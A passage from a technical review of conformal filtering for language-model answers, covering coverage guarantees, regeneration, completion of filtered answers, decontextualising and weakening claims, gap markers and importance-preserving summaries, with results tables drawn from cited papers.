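The coverage guarantee applies to text written before the model stops, and a rewritten step is new text. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 30% of the time, and a check flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. If the model stops whenever the check flags a step, a wrong step gets through $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ of the time. If it rewrites the step until the check passes, and each attempt is independent, the figure is

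$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.69} \approx 8.7\%.$$

Stopping always counts as safe, but a rewritten step may be wrong. The real figure could be higher, because second attempts are rarely independent of the first. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a model regenerates the end of an already flawed line of reasoning, it typically continues along similar lines.

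Mo and colleagues' system for scientific questions is built around regeneration. It checks a solution sentence by sentence, stops at the first one it flags as too risky, and has the model continue from the accepted sentences. Problems took about two attempts on average. They report 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a physics benchmark, and a coverage guarantee at a 90% target.

There are reasons to treat these results with caution. The paper's theory closely reproduces that of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, including much of the wording. The paper gives GPT-4's baseline accuracy on PhyX as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in others. The system runs on a different model, Doubao, yet the baseline used to judge its components has exactly the same scores as GPT-4. One version without the dependency graph reached 53.1% accuracy on PhyX, which was higher than the full system's accuracy.

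Their proof treats the dependency graph as a fixed function of the question and the finished answer, and correctly concludes that adding the graph preserves exchangeability. But this doesn't establish that regenerated answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. If the calibration answers are first drafts and the new answers have been through several retries, the two sets are not exchangeable. If the calibrated threshold also determines when to retry, changing it changes the answers used to calibrate it.

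One way to restore the guarantee is to calibrate the whole procedure. The developer would fix the retry rule in advance, run it on every calibration question, have people label the finished answers, and then set a threshold for filtering them. The rule can allow the number of retries to vary from question to question. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated sampling, provided that the decision to stop never uses the correct answer. Labelling finished answers to a fresh set of questions would test whether coverage holds in practice.

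Cheung and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee, which covers only the steps they keep and treats any continuation as unchecked. They gave the kept steps to four models and asked them to finish the problem. They compared this with giving the model only the question, the full original solution, or the full solution only if it passed a calibrated check. On arithmetic and GSM8K problems, giving the kept steps led to more correct answers than the best alternative in five of eight cases, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points.

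When the original solution was wrong and the kept steps ended before its first error, the models scored about 6 points higher than from the question alone. When the kept steps included an error, the models scored 20 points lower.

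## Checking and restoring the context that filtering removes

A filtered answer can meet its coverage target and still be hard to follow, or stop before it answers the question. Developers can test for both problems and partly repair them, but several of the repairs add text that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Whether the answer is still there

The easiest check is whether the output still contains a final answer. With either filter at a 90% target, 64% of the error-free MATH outputs of Rubin-Toles and colleagues contained the correct final answer. The other 36% contained no final answer, since an error-free output can't contain a wrong one.

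GPT-4's original solutions were error-free 72% of the time, and presumably nearly all of those reached an answer. Filtering raised the error-free share to about 90%, but only about $0.9 \times 64\% = 58\%$ of the filtered outputs were error-free and also answered the question. Filtering therefore probably left fewer solutions that were both correct and complete.

A program can detect this loss by checking whether filtering removed the claim that states the answer. It can then warn the user without affecting coverage.

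### Whether a reader can check the reasoning

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested whether the outputs were legible, meaning clear and easy to check, with language models as the readers. They used targets of 80%, 85% and 90%, and picked cases in which the two filters returned different, non-empty outputs that either both contained a false claim or both contained none. The model saw the question and one output, and had to say whether the output contained any errors.

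The results are percentages of all the outputs that each judge graded. A false alarm is an error-free output that the judge flagged.

| Answers written by | Judge | False alarms, premise-keeping filter | False alarms, claim-by-claim filter | Missed errors, premise-keeping filter | Missed errors, claim-by-claim filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 17 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
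| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 26 | 36 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The premise-keeping filter did better in all eight comparisons, although some of the differences are small. In the first row, GPT-4o flagged about 22% of the error-free outputs from the premise-keeping filter and 41% of those from the claim-by-claim filter. It failed to flag about 8% and 23%, respectively, of the outputs that contained an error.

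Some of the difference in false alarms probably arises because GPT-4o flagged missing steps, not because it got the mathematics wrong. A judge who reads "setting these equal" after seeing only one slope may object to the missing step, and the scoring counts that objection as a mistake because every remaining line is true. The effect on a user is much the same, since a gap casts doubt on a correct answer.

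The main limitation is that no people took part. A person may get stuck at a gap that a model fills easily, and newer models probably fill such gaps more easily than GPT-4o did. The sample was also small. If the test used the same 50 MATH questions as the other experiments, three targets give at most 150 pairs, and each question can appear in up to three pairs.

A developer could also use a judge like this as a last check and withhold any output it flags. In the first row, this would remove 39% of the premise-keeping filter's outputs, and about 3% of the rest would contain a false claim, down from 24% before the check. For the claim-by-claim filter, it would remove 49% of outputs, and about 10% of the rest would contain a false claim. Withholding an output never weakens the coverage guarantee.

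### Completing a filtered answer

A filtered solution may also be useful as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original question together with the kept claims, which the prompt called "starter work", and asked it to fill in the rest. They counted the result as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were correct. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Target | Original answers | Completed from premise-keeping filter | Completed from claim-by-claim filter |
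|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28 | 10 | 26 |
| 90% | 28 | 10.88 | 16.56 |
| 85% | 28 | 14 | 18.84 |

At the 90% target, about 10% of the filtered answers given to GPT-4 should have failed the standard of the filter that produced them. When GPT-4 completed answers from the premise-keeping filter, the results were wrong about that often, so it seems to have added few mistakes or corrected about as many as it added. With the claim-by-claim filter, the error rate was more than six percentage points above 10%, which suggests that missing steps caused GPT-4 to make more mistakes. At the 95% target, the claim-by-claim filter probably left so little text that GPT-4 was almost starting again.

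If the test used 50 questions, the difference between the filters at the 90% target is only about three answers. The test also didn't include a comparison with a plain second attempt, or with showing GPT-4 its full original answer and asking it to look for mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. Cheung and colleagues ran a similar test with comparisons of this kind and found smaller gains.

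As with rewritten steps, the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the completed answer. The 10.88% error rate was measured on one set of questions and could be higher on another.

### Why another test found that filtering spoils answers

In the rewriting experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the subgraph filter did much worse, spoiling between 39% and 77% of the originally right answers, depending on the model and dataset. At the 90% target, the completion test spoiled at most $10.88/72$, or 15%, of GPT-4's right answers, even if all the remaining errors were on questions that GPT-4 had originally answered correctly.

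The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | Three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Original answers that were wrong | 28% | 24% to 82% |
| Target coverage | 85%, 90% and 95% | 80% |
| After filtering | GPT-4 completes the solution | No completion prompt given |
| Standard for a right answer | All new claims and reasoning are correct | Final answer matches a reference answer |

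The most important difference is probably the completion step, which can replace a deleted conclusion. Such deletions are more common with weaker models. When half of the original answers contain an error, even an 80% target needs a strict threshold, which also removes conclusions from good answers.

However, in Wang and colleagues' test, subgraph filtering also turned between 5% and 33% of the wrong answers into right ones, which deleting claims alone can't do. Either their models wrote something after filtering, or the reference answers were unreliable. A fairer comparison would have one model complete the same filtered outputs, and would count both the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it made wrong.

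### One answer repaired in several ways

Suppose someone asks whether the food in a freezer survived a power cut. The freezer was full and nobody opened it. A model that has looked up the power company's notices replies:

1. The power was off for nine hours.
2. A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days.
3. So the food is still frozen.

The power was actually off for seven hours, so claim 1 is false, and the filter gives it a high risk score. Claim 3 relies on the other two claims and is true. A developer could handle this in several ways:

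| Treatment | What the reader sees | All claims true? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete claim 1 | A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days. So the food is still frozen. | Yes | No |
| Also delete what relies on it | A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days. | Yes | Yes |
| Weaken claim 1 | The power was off for less than a day. A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days. So the food is still frozen. | Yes | Yes |
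| Mark the gap but keep claim 3 | (Removed: an uncertain claim about the length of the power cut.) A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days. So the food is still frozen. | Yes | No |
| Turn the missing premise into a condition | A full freezer that stays shut keeps food frozen for about two days. So if the power was off for less than a day, the food is still frozen. | Yes | Yes |

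Weakening works well here because the conclusion depends only on roughly how long the cut lasted. The conditional version is nearly as good for someone who remembers when the lights came back on. From the marked gap, that person can see what to check, but the premise is still missing.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

The conditional version is an example of decontextualisation, which means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. Fact-checkers use it because a claim with too little context can match the wrong evidence. For example, an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson might say that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A page about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm the claim.

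In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) require the rewritten claim to identify the people, events and context unambiguously while adding as little as possible. If several versions are clear enough, they choose the one that the most documents would support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a version that adds her date of birth and her club, which few documents mention.

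The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a page about the right person. The original short claims scored 68.7%, and three methods of rewriting them with GPT-4 scored between 73.4% and 76.2%. The method designed to meet both requirements scored 74.7% overall but had the highest accuracy on unsupported claims, at 38.8% compared with 22.4% for the original claims. That is still poor, though newer models would probably do better.

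Adding too much context to a claim can also make the filter delete true facts. When a rewritten claim combines a true fact with a false one, the whole claim is false, and a filter that works properly deletes both. Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% to 9.6% of rewrites of another set of 812 claims, depending on the prompt. If such rewrites occur independently, between 11% and 51% of seven-claim answers would contain at least one.

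A claim in a chain of reasoning may need its premise as well as a name. A developer could attach the premise as a reason ("because the tank holds 8 litres, it takes 4 minutes to fill") or as a condition ("if the tank holds 8 litres, it takes 4 minutes to fill"). The first version is false if the tank doesn't hold 8 litres, while the second can still be true. If every claim included all its premises, it would contain its whole proof. Filtering could then never separate a claim from its premises, but one doubtful premise would make every claim that repeated it doubtful too.

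The same approach can keep a qualification with the claim it qualifies. A claim that a court convicted someone of fraud is clear and true without the later appeal, so the two requirements don't require mentioning the appeal. But a developer can have the splitting step join the conviction and the appeal into one claim, "a court convicted her in 1990, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1992", so that the filter has to keep both parts or delete both.

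The ordinary guarantee applies to rewritten claims if the rewriting is part of the splitting step and the developer treats calibration answers and new answers in the same way. But rewriting the claims after filtering produces new text that was not tested during calibration.

### Weakening a claim instead of deleting it

A developer can weaken a claim by adding "possibly" or by making it less specific. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, prefer the second option, because people interpret words like "possibly" differently and it is hard to judge whether such statements are correct. Their method works like this:

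1. Ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity, which gives a series of larger and larger sets.
3. For each set, have a language model write a statement that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
4. Use labelled questions to decide how many of the 100 answers the statement has to cover.

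When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kiev, which is wrong. The next, vaguer answer was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, which is also wrong. A still vaguer answer, a major cultural centre of Ukraine, was correct.

Making answers vaguer can greatly increase their accuracy. GPT-4o correctly answers 38.2% of SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues got a higher score from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, by making its answers less specific. As the answers became vaguer, the information they conveyed beyond the question fell steadily. On this benchmark, making answers vaguer also gave much higher accuracy than declining to answer the questions with less certain answers.

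The statements don't always match their sets. In a manual check of 53 examples, the statements covered 91% of the answers in their sets, and 81% of the answers they covered were in those sets. A larger set can therefore produce a statement that excludes an answer the previous one allowed, so loosening a claim may occasionally make it wrong. Jiang and colleagues calibrate with Learn Then Test because it doesn't require the risk to change in only one direction.

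Unlike the guarantee for deletion, theirs limits the average rate of wrong answers and holds with a chosen level of confidence for the particular calibration set. But it applies to one claim at a time. If each of seven claims is wrong 5% of the time, up to 35% of whole answers could contain an error. Controlling that rate would require calibrating on whole answers.

Jiang and colleagues tested short questions and claims from biographies. They did not test chains of reasoning, where weakening one claim can undermine the next. In the tank example, suppose the filter replaces "the tank holds 8 litres" with "the tank holds between 5 and 10 litres". At 2 litres a minute, the tank takes between 2.5 and 5 minutes to fill, so "4 minutes" no longer follows. The developer would have to weaken the later claims to match or delete those that no longer follow.

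### Marking the gap

A marker noting that the filter removed an uncertain claim takes less work than a rewrite and needs no new calibration. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof requires only that an output with no claims counts as correct. The marker makes no claim about the subject, so adding it can't make a correct answer incorrect. But it can't make an incoherent answer coherent, as the freezer example shows.

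A note saying "the filter removed an error here" would often be false, because filters remove many true claims. A label such as "a claim about the length of the power cut" is more helpful than a row of dots, but it must not repeat the doubtful content. "A claim that the cut lasted nine hours" would show the reader the false figure again.

The dependency graph can show where markers are most useful. In the premise-keeping filter's output, a marker mainly shows where a line of reasoning stops, but it could be more useful for the overturned conviction. The graph has an arrow from the conviction to the appeal, so a program can detect that the conviction was kept while the claim directly after it was deleted. The program could then add a note that the filter removed an uncertain later claim about the conviction. The reader still wouldn't know about the appeal, but would have a reason to look further.

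No one seems to have published a test of whether such markers help. Repeating the legibility and completion tests with markers in the filtered text would be an easy way to find out.

### Guaranteeing that important content stays

Ordinary conformal filters control what gets in and promise nothing about what remains. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, reverse this for summaries made of sentences from a document. Let $y^*$ be the set of sentences that people consider important and $y$ the set that the summary keeps. Their guarantee is

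$$P\left(\frac{|y \cap y^*|}{|y^*|} \ge \beta\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, at least 80% of summaries must keep at least 80% of the important sentences.

A language model gives each sentence an importance score, and the filter deletes sentences with low scores. For each calibration document, Kuwahara and colleagues find the highest threshold that keeps the required share of important sentences. For new documents, they use the $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$-th smallest of these thresholds, which is the 20th smallest when there are 100 calibration documents and $\alpha = 0.2$. The proof uses the same ranking argument as the proof for factuality.

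At these settings, with scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Documents | Sentences labelled important (%) | Sentences removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10 | 37 |
| Customer-service conversations | 27 | 49 |
| News articles | 10 | 26 |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 81 | 14 |

The summaries are much longer than they would be with perfect scores. On the earnings calls, 90% of the sentences were unimportant, but the filter could remove only 37% of all sentences and still meet its target.

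The same calibration would work for a model's answer if annotators marked the claims that a reader must not lose, such as the successful appeal. Wang and colleagues' no-miss target is an extreme version that treats every true claim as important. Marking only the essential claims should let the filter remove more.

A risk filter may delete a claim that an importance filter would keep, for example if the appeal is important but has a high risk score. One safe response is to return nothing whenever this happens. Suppose the importance filter misses an important true claim in at most 5% of answers, and the risk filter lets a fault through in at most 5%. Then at most 10% of outputs either contain a fault or are non-empty but lack an important true claim. This approach produces more empty answers, and neither filter can add a qualification that the model never wrote.

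### Turning the claims back into prose

Any of these methods can end with a language model rewriting the claims as fluent text, and this last step can undo the guarantee. Kuwahara and colleagues measured the effect on the earnings calls by telling GPT-4o mini to improve the flow of the selected sentences while keeping all the information. After rewriting, fewer summaries kept enough of the important content, and the guarantee no longer applied. They were still much better than the summaries GPT-4o mini produced when asked to summarise the whole document while keeping a given share of the important content. The whole-document summaries met the requirement only 55% to 70% of the time, against a target of 80%, and were no shorter.

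This supports choosing the content and writing the text as separate steps. It also shows that the result still needs checking even when the instruction is to keep everything. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o mini judged what had been kept.

Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text, so that users can check the merging. The guarantee then applies to the list, even if merging introduces errors into the text. A guarantee for the merged text itself requires their slower calibration, in which people judge the merged texts.

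*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a family of output distributions from which the model's answer is sampled, rather than a threshold for deleting claims from a finished answer.
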